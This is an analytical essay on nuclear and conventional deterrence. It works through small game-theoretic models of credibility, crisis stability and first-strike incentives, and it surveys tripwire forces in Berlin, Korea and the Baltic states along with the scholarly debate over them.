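# Whether cheaper retaliation deters or provokes a first strike

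## The question and a small model

Deterrence is the attempt to keep someone from acting by making him expect to suffer for it. A country that cannot stop an invasion at the border may still prevent one if the invader expects a punishment that will outweigh whatever he takes. The economist Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first came out in 1960 and gave the subject much of its vocabulary, described deterrence as influencing another party's choices through his expectations of how we will behave. Deterrence doesn't have to involve weapons, and Schelling's cases include gangsters, union negotiators and small children. Most of the literature, though, concerns states and retaliation, the punishment a defender inflicts after an attack.

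Retaliation usually hurts the side that carries it out, and it comes after the attack has already happened. A defender who weighs only what it would lose and gain at that moment may prefer to do nothing, and an attacker who foresees this will discount the threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether America would launch its missiles on behalf of France. Credibility is the probability the attacker assigns to the defender carrying out its threat. Execution cost is the cost to the defender of retaliating, in money, lives or exposure to a further blow.

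A lower execution cost should prevent attacks by making the threat of retaliation more believable, but it can also give an attacker reasons to strike first. When retaliation is more likely, the attacker has more reason to destroy the means of carrying it out. An attacker may also want to move before the new capability is ready, or may fear that a defender who can fight at low cost will start fights. The effect depends largely on the kind of first strike, meaning the opening attack in a crisis. In a limited challenge, the attacker takes something of value, such as territory, and leaves the defender able to retaliate. In a disarming strike, the attacker tries to destroy the means of retaliation.

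Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by striking first, even if it thinks war is possible. This stability depends heavily on survivability, the chance that a side's retaliatory forces survive a disarming strike. Schelling argued that the balance between two powers that can each obliterate the other is stable only when neither can strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers a narrower definition, under which a crisis is unstable only if the incentive to use nuclear weapons first comes from fear that the other side is about to use them. An attack out of greed would then be a failure of deterrence, not of crisis stability. Acton also separates crisis stability from first-strike stability, which concerns technical matters such as silo hardness and missile accuracy. Good technical conditions are necessary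 for a stable crisis but do not guarantee one, because panic, bad advice or a misread message can still lead a government to strike. The wider definition suits a question about every motive for striking first, including greed.

### Three meanings of "cheaper"

Cheap retaliation can mean retaliation with a low execution cost, such as a weapon that spares the defender's pilots or a response that does not expose the defender's cities. A lower execution cost affects deterrence only by making retaliation more likely, since the attacker suffers just as much if it comes. Schelling wrote that when you threaten to hurt somebody, how much it would hurt you too need not make a critical difference, provided he believes you. Pedestrians stop trucks this way when they step out against the lights. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat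 must hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out. A defender whom everyone already believes therefore gains little deterrence from a lower execution cost.

Commitment can also become cheaper. A commitment is a step the defender takes beforehand that leaves it unable, or very unwilling, to back down later, and the commitment cost is the defender's cost of taking that step. Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who sees this must choose between accepting $16,000 and losing the sale. The commitment fails if the seller can find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet.

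A small game that Slantchev sets out shows how much such a step is worth. Two sides each choose whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0; if one does, it gets 1 and the other loses 1; if both do, each loses 5. When neither side can commit, Slantchev considers it sensible to predict that each escalates one time in five, which gives each an average of -0.2. If one side visibly removes its own option of backing down, the other faces certain escalation and yields, because it prefers losing 1 to losing 5. The committed side then gets 1, so it would give up as much as 1.2 to be in that position.

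But the other side may be making the same calculation, and if both bind themselves at once, each loses 5. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a bargaining game in which neither side can be sure that its attempt to commit will succeed. When the cost of an attempt is low enough, the game has a single equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), in which war breaks out with positive probability. They compare this with the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where by one historian's account the French and British built forts to claim land, wanted no war, and found after their forces clashed that neither could back down. So a lower commitment cost helps a defender when only the defender can commit, but it is much less clearly beneficial when both sides can.

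Finally, retaliation may be cheap because it does little damage. This tends to make the threat easier to believe, but also easier for the attacker to bear. Schelling held that, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, a deterrent threat can be too large only if its size makes people doubt it.

President Kennedy faced this difficulty in the 1961 crisis over West Berlin. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, Schelling sent him a memorandum on the assumption that an early threat of all-out nuclear assault would not be credible enough to protect the city. Schelling proposed planning for a limited use of nuclear weapons, meant to raise the Soviet sense of risk rather than to destroy particular targets. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department objected that three American weapons might bring six Soviet ones, and then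 twelve American ones, until one side decided to use the advantages of a first strike instead. Neither man had evidence about what Soviet leaders would do. But Nitze's objection points to the danger of a smaller retaliation, which is more credible but leaves the other side with forces and a reason to use them early.

### A worked model

Suppose an attacker wants a prize worth 4 units to it. If it mounts a limited challenge and the defender does nothing, it keeps the prize. If the defender retaliates, the attacker loses the prize and also suffers 6 units of damage. If p is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of the challenge is 4(1 - p) - 6p = 4 - 10p. Staying quiet is worth 0, so the threat deters the challenge when p exceeds 0.4.

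The value of p depends on the defender. Suppose retaliating is worth 3 to the defender, perhaps because it recovers part of what was lost or discourages later attackers. The defender then retaliates whenever its execution cost is below 3. Only the defender knows this cost. If the attacker thinks every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely, p is 0.3, the challenge is worth 1.0, and the attacker goes ahead. If new equipment lowers the top of the range from 10 to 6, p rises to 0.5, the challenge is worth -1.0, and the attacker does not go ahead.

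So far, cheaper retaliation only deters attack. But the attacker may also consider a disarming strike, which succeeds with probability s and lets the attacker keep the prize without retaliation. If the strike fails, retaliation is certain. Preparing the strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5 in either case. The disarming strike is therefore worth 4s - 6(1 - s) - 0.5, or 10s - 6.5, which does not depend on p.

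| What the attacker does | Worth when p = 0.3 | Worth when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Limited challenge | 1.0 | -1.0 |
| Disarming strike, s = 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disarming strike, s = 0.4 | -2.5 | -2.5 |

When s = 0.7, the defender's forces are badly exposed. Before the cost of retaliation falls, the attacker prefers the limited challenge, worth 1.0, to the disarming strike, worth 0.5. Afterwards the challenge has a negative payoff but the disarming strike is still worth 0.5, so the attacker launches the disarming strike. The defender now faces an attack on its arsenal instead of the probable loss of the prize. When s = 0.4, the disarming strike is not worth attempting either, so the same fall in cost brings peace.

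With these numbers, cheaper retaliation turns a limited challenge into a disarming strike only in a narrow range, when s is between 0.65 and 0.75. Below 0.65, where survivability is above 0.35, a disarming strike is not worthwhile. Above 0.75, the attacker would choose one even at the old, higher execution cost. The dangerous range is wider if the threat was weaker to begin with. Starting from p = 0.1, where the challenge is worth 3.0, it runs from 0.65 to 0.95. A defender whose threat had little credibility therefore has the most credibility to gain, but also the most reason to protect its forces before it advertises the improvement.

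The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed disarming strike meets certain retaliation. The assumption is plausible for nuclear war; Schelling thought a nation hit by a major nuclear blow would have a powerful incentive to strike back with equal or greater force. It is less plausible for an attack that disables equipment and kills few people. If the defender hesitated just as much after a failed disarming strike as after a limited challenge, the disarming strike would be worth 3.5 - 10p(1 - s) to the attacker. At s = 0.7 that is 2.6 before the cut in cost and 2.0 after it. The attacker would launch the disarming strike in both cases, so cheaper retaliation would reduce the strike's value but neither prevent nor cause it.

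The value of the limited challenge also depends on how much damage retaliation does. If the damage is D instead of 6, the challenge is worth 4 - (4 + D)p. If the new means of retaliation raises p to 0.5 but does damage of only 2, the challenge is worth 1.0, the same as before. With damage below 2, the attacker finds the challenge more attractive than before. At p = 0.5, retaliation deters the challenge only if the damage exceeds 4.

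In all of these sums, an attacker who stays quiet is safe. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that a threat deters in proportion to the chance that the defender carries it out after a provocation, minus the chance that the defender carries it out without one. Suppose cheaper retaliation makes the defender look so ready to fight that the attacker sees a one-in-five chance of suffering the damage of 6 even if it does nothing. Staying quiet is then worth -1.2, so the limited challenge, at -1.0, becomes the better choice even though p is still 0.5. Myerson concludes that a defender needs credible restraint as well as credible resolve, and that powerful states tend to have more trouble with restraint.

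### What the model leaves out

The attacker in this model chooses once, between taking the whole prize and taking none of it. Real attackers can take part of it, and Slantchev describes the "salami tactics" by which a state advances in steps too small to set off the threatened response. The model shows why cheaper retaliation may not stop them. Suppose the attacker takes a tenth of the prize, worth 0.4, and the defender's reason to retaliate shrinks in proportion, from 3 to 0.3. With costs spread between 0 and 6, p is only 0.05, and taking the slice still gains the attacker 0.08 on average. The same is true, with different gains, of any slice under half the prize. Schelling's remedy was to slice the threat as well, with a modest punishment for each step. The defender has more reason to carry out each punishment because it also serves as a lesson for later steps.

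The defender in the model also cannot hide its forces, strike first or build a reputation over several crises. The two sides do not negotiate, although war destroys things that both value and some peaceful settlement would usually suit both better. The model also keeps s fixed while the execution cost falls, but in practice a change of equipment is likely to alter both. Many small scattered weapons may be harder to destroy than a few large ones, so buying them could raise both credibility and survivability. A cheap system that relies on a single control centre could lower survivability.

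Whatever the particular numbers, as long as s stays fixed and a quiet attacker is safe, a higher p never turns peace into an attack. It can only stop or redirect an attacker who was going to attack anyway. Cheaper retaliation can therefore start a new conflict only through some other mechanism, and the literature describes several. An attacker who expects the cheaper means of retaliation to be ready next year may act this year, while the threat is still weak. Two sides that both prefer peace may attack because each fears the other will attack first, which Baliga and Sjöström call the Hobbesian trap. And a rival who expects a bolder defender to answer every concession with a new demand may, as Myerson warns, rationally decide to fight now.

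## 1954 to 1962: vulnerable bombers and the fear of surprise attack

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, announced that the United States would meet aggression mainly with the threat of nuclear attack, at places of its own choosing, instead of keeping enough troops to fight wherever the Soviet Union or its allies moved. The policy became known as massive retaliation. It appealed partly because armies were expensive and the country already owned the bombers, and Dulles promised more security for less money. The policy made the threat less expensive to maintain, but carrying it out would have invited whatever nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver in reply. That danger was high and growing, so a threat to bomb Moscow over a small war in Asia was hard to believe.

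An enemy who doubted the threat of all-out retaliation could try a limited challenge. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that an enemy who believed the threat but meant to move anyway had every incentive to open with an all-out strike, because the threat removed the lesser courses of action. He also saw, as Myerson did much later, that restraint has to be credible. If the United States looked too capable of a surprise attack, the Soviet Union might strike first to avoid losing its own forces.

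### From owning bombers to keeping them

In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began studying where to base American bombers. Airfields near the Soviet border shortened the flight to the target but were within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Wohlstetter and his colleagues came to treat this exposure as the main problem. He wrote the 1956 report *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* with Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and took the argument to a wider public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He held that a bomber force deters only to the extent that it can survive an attack and still reach its targets. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a short RAND paper that put some of this argument into algebra,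 credits Wohlstetter with the point that American forces could be so exposed to an attack without warning that their retaliation would do less damage than the Russians had suffered in the past.

Schelling reasoned that if the other side strikes first, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. By this count a country could lose nine-tenths of its deterrent while keeping all its aircraft. The American force was also concentrated. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large part of the B-36 fleet, then the main American means of retaliation. In November 1957 the head of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, put a third of his force on alert, ready to take off before an attack arrived.

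The change of question also changed the value of defences. A system with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would do little to reassure the people who lived there, but one that saved a large fraction of the bombers might be more than enough to guarantee unbearable retaliation against the Soviet Union. A defence that forced the attacker to send three times as many aircraft also mattered more at the bomber bases than at the city, because a larger attack was harder to sneak past the warning system.

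### When fear feeds on fear

Exposed forces on both sides raised the danger of the Hobbesian trap, in which each government attacks for fear that the other will. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understood their situation could fall into this trap. He pictured a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

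Schelling tried treating each of these layers as an addition to the danger, and rejected the approach. It involves estimating the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, then the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, then the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and combining them all. Nothing in such a series connects one estimate with the next, so every layer needs a new guess, and the final answer is no more reliable than those guesses.

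His first proper model gives each side just one basic source of danger. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and suffering a surprise attack -0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has any underlying reason to attack. Now add a chance, P, that a side which has decided to wait will attack all the same, through irrationality or some mistake. Both sides know P. If it is the same for both, and the other side has decided to wait, the choice looks like this:

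| P for each side | Worth of waiting | Worth of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Below 0.5 both sides wait, and war is no more likely than accidents alone would make it. Above 0.5 both attack. In general, if a successful surprise is worth h, both sides do better to wait as long as P is less than 1 - h. The probabilities never gradually build on each other. If the known chance of an accident is too small to make either side attack, each can work this out about the other, so neither needs to fear an attack made out of fear, and the "he thinks we think" reasoning goes no further.

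This result depends on both sides knowing the chances of an accident, an assumption that later models of mutual fear drop. It also depends on two players who can both see that waiting is best trusting each other to wait. When P is 0.2, a side that for any reason expects an attack does better to attack as well, since it then gets 0 instead of -0.4. Schelling thought this second assumption modest, but he conceded that somebody might be tempted to play safe if peace were only slightly better than a successful surprise.

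In the model, more survivable forces lower the chance that a surprise attack succeeds. Suppose that a successful surprise is worth 1.2, more than peace. If surprise always succeeds, both sides attack, whatever the value of P. If it succeeds only half the time, and otherwise brings the same result as a simultaneous attack, an attempt is worth 0.6, and both sides wait as long as P is below 0.4. Making surprise less likely to succeed can therefore restrain a government that would rather win a war than keep the peace, as well as one that is merely frightened. Schelling drew the odd but logical conclusion that a country could gain from being less able to surprise its rival, and might even benefit from improving the rival's warning system.

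Small fears do multiply in a different kind of model, in which each side responds by degrees. The more frightened the nervous householder is, the likelier he is to shoot, and the burglar sees this and grows more frightened too. But this explanation depends on nervousness, and Schelling wanted one that applied to calculating governments, which he found in the warning system. A radar crew can wait for strong evidence and risk missing a real attack, or act on weak evidence and risk mistaking a seagull for a bomber. If an enemy attack becomes more likely, it is rational to accept weaker evidence. This raises the chance of attacking on a false alarm, which gives the enemy a reason to accept weaker evidence too, and so on.

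Whether the process settles depends on the size of each response. Suppose that a new fault adds one percentage point to one side's chance of attacking by mistake, and that each side answers a one-point rise in the other's chance with a rise of half a point in its own. The two sides' chances end up 1.3 and 0.7 points higher than before. If each side answers with 0.9 of a point, the chances rise by 5.3 and 4.7 points. If each answers with a full point, the increases never settle. The Keynesian multiplier works the same way: extra spending sets off further rounds of spending, which die away only if each round is smaller than the last. Schelling had spent the late 1940s building economic models of that kind.

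In this second model, both sides would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence before attacking. When the two are equally likely to attack deliberately, and a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, they would do best to have no warning systems at all. But neither side can easily check what standard the other will apply in an emergency. An agreement would therefore have to cover visible things, such as weapons poorly suited to surprise attack, or better radar for both sides.

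The model resembled arguments made at the time. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained in 1958 that meteors showed up on Soviet radar screens too. If Soviet bombers took off in response to such a signal, he said, the Soviet and American air fleets might notice each other over the Arctic and each conclude that a real attack was under way.

The model also shows how making a government less reluctant to retaliate could be dangerous even when nobody wants war. Such a government would probably also worry less about retaliating by mistake. It would then accept weaker evidence of an attack, and a rival that saw this would have a reason to do the same.

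### Ellsberg's threshold

How likely must an enemy attack be before striking first becomes the better choice? Ellsberg answered with a single inequality, which he applied to the Soviet Union. Let N be the value to Soviet leaders of having no all-out war, F the value of striking first, and S the value of being hit first and striking second. Let q be the probability, in their eyes, that the United States will attack if they wait. Waiting is worth (1 - q)N + qS, and striking is worth F, so waiting is better as long as

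(N - F) - q(N - S) > 0.

Striking first is the better choice when q exceeds (N - F)/(N - S), which Ellsberg called the critical risk. Suppose N is 100, F is 60 and S is 0. The critical risk is 0.4, and Soviet leaders would do better to strike if they thought an American attack more likely than that. If the United States protects its bombers, so that a Soviet first strike meets heavy retaliation and F falls to 20, the critical risk rises to 0.8. If F falls to S, the Soviet Union gains nothing by striking first, even when it is certain of an attack.

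Ellsberg's formula gives a gloomier result than Schelling's first model for the same payoffs. With values of 1, 0.5 and -0.5, the threshold is one-third in Ellsberg's formula and one-half in Schelling's model. The thresholds differ because Ellsberg's attacker always strikes first, while in Schelling's model both sides may attack at the same moment, in which case the attacker gains nothing.

Ellsberg used the inequality to examine a proposal to place medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would sit at fixed, unprotected sites and take a long time to prepare for launch. F would fall only a little, because the Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack. But S would fall sharply, because the missiles would do great damage if the United States struck first. If, for illustration, F falls from 60 to 58 and S from 0 to -40, the critical risk drops from 0.4 to 0.3. A Soviet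 first strike becomes slightly less rewarding but easier to justify, because waiting is much more dangerous than before.

The missiles would also lower the United States' critical risk, because they would add to what it could gain by striking first but do little for it if it struck second. Soviet leaders who noticed this would have reason to raise q, their estimate of the chance of an American attack, just as the level they could tolerate was falling. The United States did station missiles of this type in Britain, Italy and Turkey around 1960. In October 1962 President Kennedy privately agreed to remove the ones in Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Neither side struck, so the crisis does not test the inequality, but it shows that American leaders were willing to give up such weapons.

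Submarines and well-protected land-based missiles have nearly the opposite effect. They lower F because they survive, and they do not necessarily lower S much. Schelling drew the same distinction between weapons. At one extreme is a weapon that can hurt only cities and that the enemy cannot find, so its owner loses nothing by waiting to strike second. At the other is a weapon that can destroy enemy missiles but cannot survive an attack, so it is almost useless unless its owner fires first. Schelling therefore found missile-carrying submarines reassuring when both sides had them. He argued that the US Navy was right to look for ways to detect submarines, but that the country should hope the problem had no solution.

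### Why a higher limit can be safer

Schelling showed with a small calculation that a higher limit on missiles could make a disarming strike harder, although disarmament usually means fewer weapons. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Firing one missile at each target would leave half the targets intact, two would leave a quarter, and three would leave an eighth.

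| Missiles on the defending side | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs | Survivors if the attacker has only an equal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | more than 1/2 | just over 200 | 100 |
| 400 | more than 3/4 | just over 800 | 200 |
| 800 | more than 7/8 | just over 2,400 | 400 |

If each side were limited to 200 missiles, a government could disarm its rival by hiding a handful of extra ones, but with a limit of 800 it would have to hide more than 1,600. The higher limit leaves more missiles for retaliation, reduces the gain from cheating, and makes falling slightly behind less alarming. Cheaper missiles could therefore make a first strike less attractive, provided that both sides spent the savings on more missiles.

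The calculation depends heavily on poor accuracy. If each attacking missile had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, an equal force firing one missile at each would leave 20 survivors out of 200, 40 out of 400, or 80 out of 800, none of which is enough. Putting several warheads on each missile, as both superpowers began to do in the 1970s, also weakens the argument. If 800 missiles carried three warheads each, they could fire three at each of 800 targets, and with an even chance of each warhead destroying its target, 100 targets would survive. Schelling assumed that each missile carried one warhead, that all were fired together, and that the attacker could not see which targets had survived the first shots. He called the example too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races, and used it to show that each proposed limit needs its own calculation.

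### What scholars now dispute

The idea of stability that came out of these studies shaped arms control for decades, including the American and Soviet agreements of 1972. Historians disagree about whether Wohlstetter, Schelling, or Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, had it first. They also question how closely Schelling at first connected it with survivability, which was Wohlstetter's subject. Schelling's 1958 paper supports this doubt. Colleagues who wanted American bombers off the ground as fast as possible disliked its central proposal, that rivals might both gain from less sensitive warning systems.

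Francis Gavin raises a broader objection in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. He finds little evidence that modern wars have begun because weapons rewarded the side that moved first, which is what Schelling and his colleagues feared. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the American fleet, but the Roosevelt administration had already made demands, including withdrawal from China, that both governments understood would probably lead to war. Most historians now attribute the First World War to deliberate political choices, whereas the strategists believed that military timetables had forced governments into a war they did not want. Britain and France had the most intense naval arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, but it did not lead to war between them.

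This history weakens the claim that exposed weapons alone are a common cause of war. It weakens the inequality less, because the inequality already accounts for politics through N, the value of having no war. N falls when a government is losing influence or faces demands it cannot accept. If it falls from 100 to 55 in the first example above, striking first is the better choice even for leaders who expect no attack at all. Ellsberg listed such setbacks, including defeats in limited wars and uprisings at home, among the ways deterrence could fail. But the algebra cannot explain why N falls, and the causes of that fall explain most of Japan's decision to attack in 1941.

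Preventing a disarming strike also conflicts with preventing a limited challenge. The United States wanted to protect Western Europe from armies larger than its own. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, argued that a strong American ability to strike first might discourage the Soviet Union from lesser attacks that could provoke such a strike. Ellsberg rejected the policy and noted that it works against preventing a disarming strike, because the better the United States does by striking first, the more reason Soviet leaders have to fear waiting. Gavin finds the same conflict within Schelling's work. In his writing on arms control, Schelling tries to reduce the risk of an unwanted war, but in his writing on coercion he recommends using that risk to make an opponent back down. Gavin attributes this conflict to American aims, which were much harder to achieve if the country accepted that each side could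 destroy the other.

Strategists also disagreed about how hard it was to build a force that could survive a first strike. Wohlstetter considered the balance delicate. Others thought a few surviving weapons would always be enough to deter an attack, because each could devastate a city. Gavin asks why arms control mattered if they were right, since a rival who built more missiles was only wasting money. Schelling's missile calculation suggests that much depends on how many missiles need to survive. If 10 are enough instead of 100, a force of 200 can face an equal force with 90 per cent accuracy and still expect to have 20 left after an attack.

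## 1960 to 1985: tripwire forces and automatic retaliation, with later tests

Even with the bombers protected, it was uncertain whether an American president would send them to war over another country's city. A government could try to remove this doubt by placing soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them, which would make it hard for the government to stay out of the war. It could also make retaliation automatic, so that no one had to decide on it at the time.

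Placing soldiers in the path of an attack makes doing nothing more damaging for the country that sent them. An automatic system retaliates without anyone first weighing the consequences. Neither method reduces the harm a country suffers by retaliating, since the war would be just as terrible.

### The garrison in West Berlin

Strategists use the term "tripwire force" for a garrison that is too small to stop an attack or slow it much, but whose loss should draw its country into war. The Western garrison in West Berlin, about 100 miles inside communist East Germany, was one example. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what its 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied troops in all, could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would put the American government's pride and reputation at stake, so the fighting could not stop there. The city was also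 too small for the Soviet Union to seize even a small part of it unnoticed.

In the first section's worked model, the defender retaliates whenever the cost of retaliating, which can be anywhere between 0 and 10, is below 3. Suppose ignoring the deaths of its soldiers would cost it another 2 units at home and abroad. It would then retaliate whenever the cost of retaliating is below 5, which raises the chance of retaliation from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers the value of a limited challenge from 1.0 to -1.0. The commitment cost is low, because a few thousand soldiers are much cheaper than an army that could hold the city.

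A tripwire force also avoids most of the dangers of exposed bombers. The garrison's purpose did not depend on its survival, so the Soviet Union could not weaken the threat by destroying the garrison. And 12,000 troops surrounded by Soviet divisions could not plausibly start a war. The garrison therefore combined a show of resolve with the credible restraint Myerson calls for. If tripwires work, they are a rare case of a small commitment that deters attack and gives the other side little reason to strike first.

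### What attackers did

Reiter and Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces add little to deterrence. A government may decide not to respond when its troops are killed. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and the public showed no outrage. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing soldiers in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993.

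Even a government that wants to respond may do so too late. An attacker who seizes territory within days can fortify it, making the war much harder for the defender. Political scientists call this a fait accompli. Suppose a quick conquest raises the top of the model's range of execution costs from 10 to 16. The defender still retaliates whenever the cost is below 5, but that now happens only 31 per cent of the time. The challenge is worth about 0.9 to the attacker, almost as much as before any troops arrived.

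The Soviet Union never attacked the tripwire garrison in West Berlin, but Berlin cannot count as a case in which a tripwire stopped an intended attack. Reiter and Poast report that Soviet and East German records contain no discussion of invading West Berlin, even as a contingency. In 1961 officials debated how to stop refugees from leaving and how the West would react if they closed the border. The garrison may still have been useful, because officials who took its deterrent effect for granted might never have discussed an invasion.

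Korea gives Reiter and Poast better evidence, because the same attacker faced a large American force and then a small one. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused, citing the American troops as one of his main reasons. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, and American officials recognised that the cuts would leave only a tripwire. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, but told Kim that the war had to be quick, so that the Americans would not have time to put up strong resistance.

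In the meantime, the Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the troop cuts were enough on their own to cause the invasion. Another explanation is that Stalin stopped expecting the United States to fight when Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, gave a speech in January 1950 that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a smokescreen, and Stalin kept worrying about American intervention. He seems to have approved the attack because he expected it to be over before the Americans could arrive in strength. American troops were in fact fighting in Korea within two weeks of the invasion, and the war lasted three years.

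The third case, Belgium in 1914, is a thought experiment, because Britain had no troops there. Germany's plan for defeating France depended on first taking the Belgian fortress city of Liège, which had 25,000 defenders when the Belgian chief of staff thought it needed 60,000. German generals mostly expected Britain to enter the war, but too late to matter. A small British force that made British entry more certain would therefore have done little to change their expectations. A force large enough to delay the Germans might have wrecked their plan, but nobody can know whether it would also have prevented the war. In 1913 Belgium had passed a law to enlarge its army from 180,000 to 250,000 men. German planners reassured themselves that this would be slow, but Reiter and Poast note that it gave Germany a reason to fight before the expansion was complete.

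Reiter and Poast conclude that a defender should send enough troops to change the outcome of the local battle, or consider reducing its commitments. The model partly supports this conclusion. Suppose a larger force repels half of all attacks, and the chance of retaliation stays at 0.3 either way. The attacker's average gain from the prize falls to 1.4 and its expected damage is 1.8, so the challenge is worth -0.4. But a larger force costs more, and an ally who feels well protected may start quarrels of its own, which Reiter and Poast acknowledge. An opponent may also think that a force strong enough to win battles could be used to attack it.

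### Would the public demand a response?

The political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested the idea that tripwires work through public opinion. They described their first experiment in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), an article for the website Good Authority. They recruited 1,200 people online and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including the number of American troops in the victim's territory, and measured how each changed support for American intervention.

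| Feature of the scenario | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present, compared with none | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands present, compared with none | about +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | about +5 |
| Even odds of success, compared with near certainty | about -6 |
| Probable failure, compared with near certainty | about -15 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected, compared with several hundred | about -8 |
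| More than 10,000 expected, compared with several hundred | about -17 |

The troops' presence mattered much less than the war's likely outcome and casualties. This helps explain the appeal of a fait accompli, since a defender who tries to reverse one is less likely to succeed and can expect more casualties. However, the aggressor in these scenarios had not attacked the American troops, so the experiment did not test the effect of their deaths.

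Musgrave and Ward (2021) ran two experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*. Attacks on tripwire troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), the published article, calls the effect at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume. Some other surveys are more favorable to tripwire theory. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which people read about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they had read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting, though people can disapprove of a president for backing down without wanting a war.

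Defenders of small deployments reply that nationalism would push a country to retaliate if its soldiers were killed. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, argues that even a small force commits the defender in this way, and that scholars underrate such forces because they cost so little at the outset. A survey about invented countries may not capture how people would feel about the deaths of real soldiers. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker expects, and foreign leaders may expect an American public outcry even though the surveys do not find one. But Stalin's insistence on speed suggests that an attacker can take the danger of intervention seriously and still go ahead.

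Governments also make an argument that depends less on the public. *Baltic Stone Soup*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported on the 2016 decision by NATO, the Western military alliance, to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. An American official said the battalions would serve to invoke NATO's mutual defence clause at once if Russia tried to annex territory there. The troops come from several countries, so an attacker could not easily fight only one ally. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, likewise calls it shortsighted and dangerous to turn away from the small American contingents that have rotated through the Baltic states.

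*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) provides the broadest evidence in defense of tripwires, using data on American allies since the Second World War. Deterrence was stronger where a larger share of American military capabilities was on the ally's own territory, and failed more often where a larger share was nearby but outside it. This supports the view that the location of forces shows commitment. But the paper does not examine small forces separately. A large force on an ally's soil also changes the local balance, so the result fits Reiter and Poast's advice about as well as it fits Schelling's.

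Small deployments may also have become easier to overrun. In *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives*, Stijnman (2026) uses the war in Ukraine to argue that drones and constant surveillance let an attacker find and hit forward troops within minutes. NATO's battlegroups in the Baltic states have 1,000 to 1,500 soldiers each, and he considers even the planned brigades of 3,000 to 5,000 too small to stop a quick land grab. In a 2016 RAND war game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours. Stijnman concludes that visible forces may encourage Russia to strike first. That seems plausible for forces meant to hold ground until help arrives, but it applies less to a pure tripwire, which would trigger intervention by being destroyed. His evidence is also about how troops survive, not what Russian leaders think.

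### Retaliation without a decision

A tripwire force leaves the final decision to retaliate with a government that a first strike might destroy. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined the most extreme remedy, a "doomsday machine" that could kill everyone on earth and would cost perhaps $10 billion. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there.

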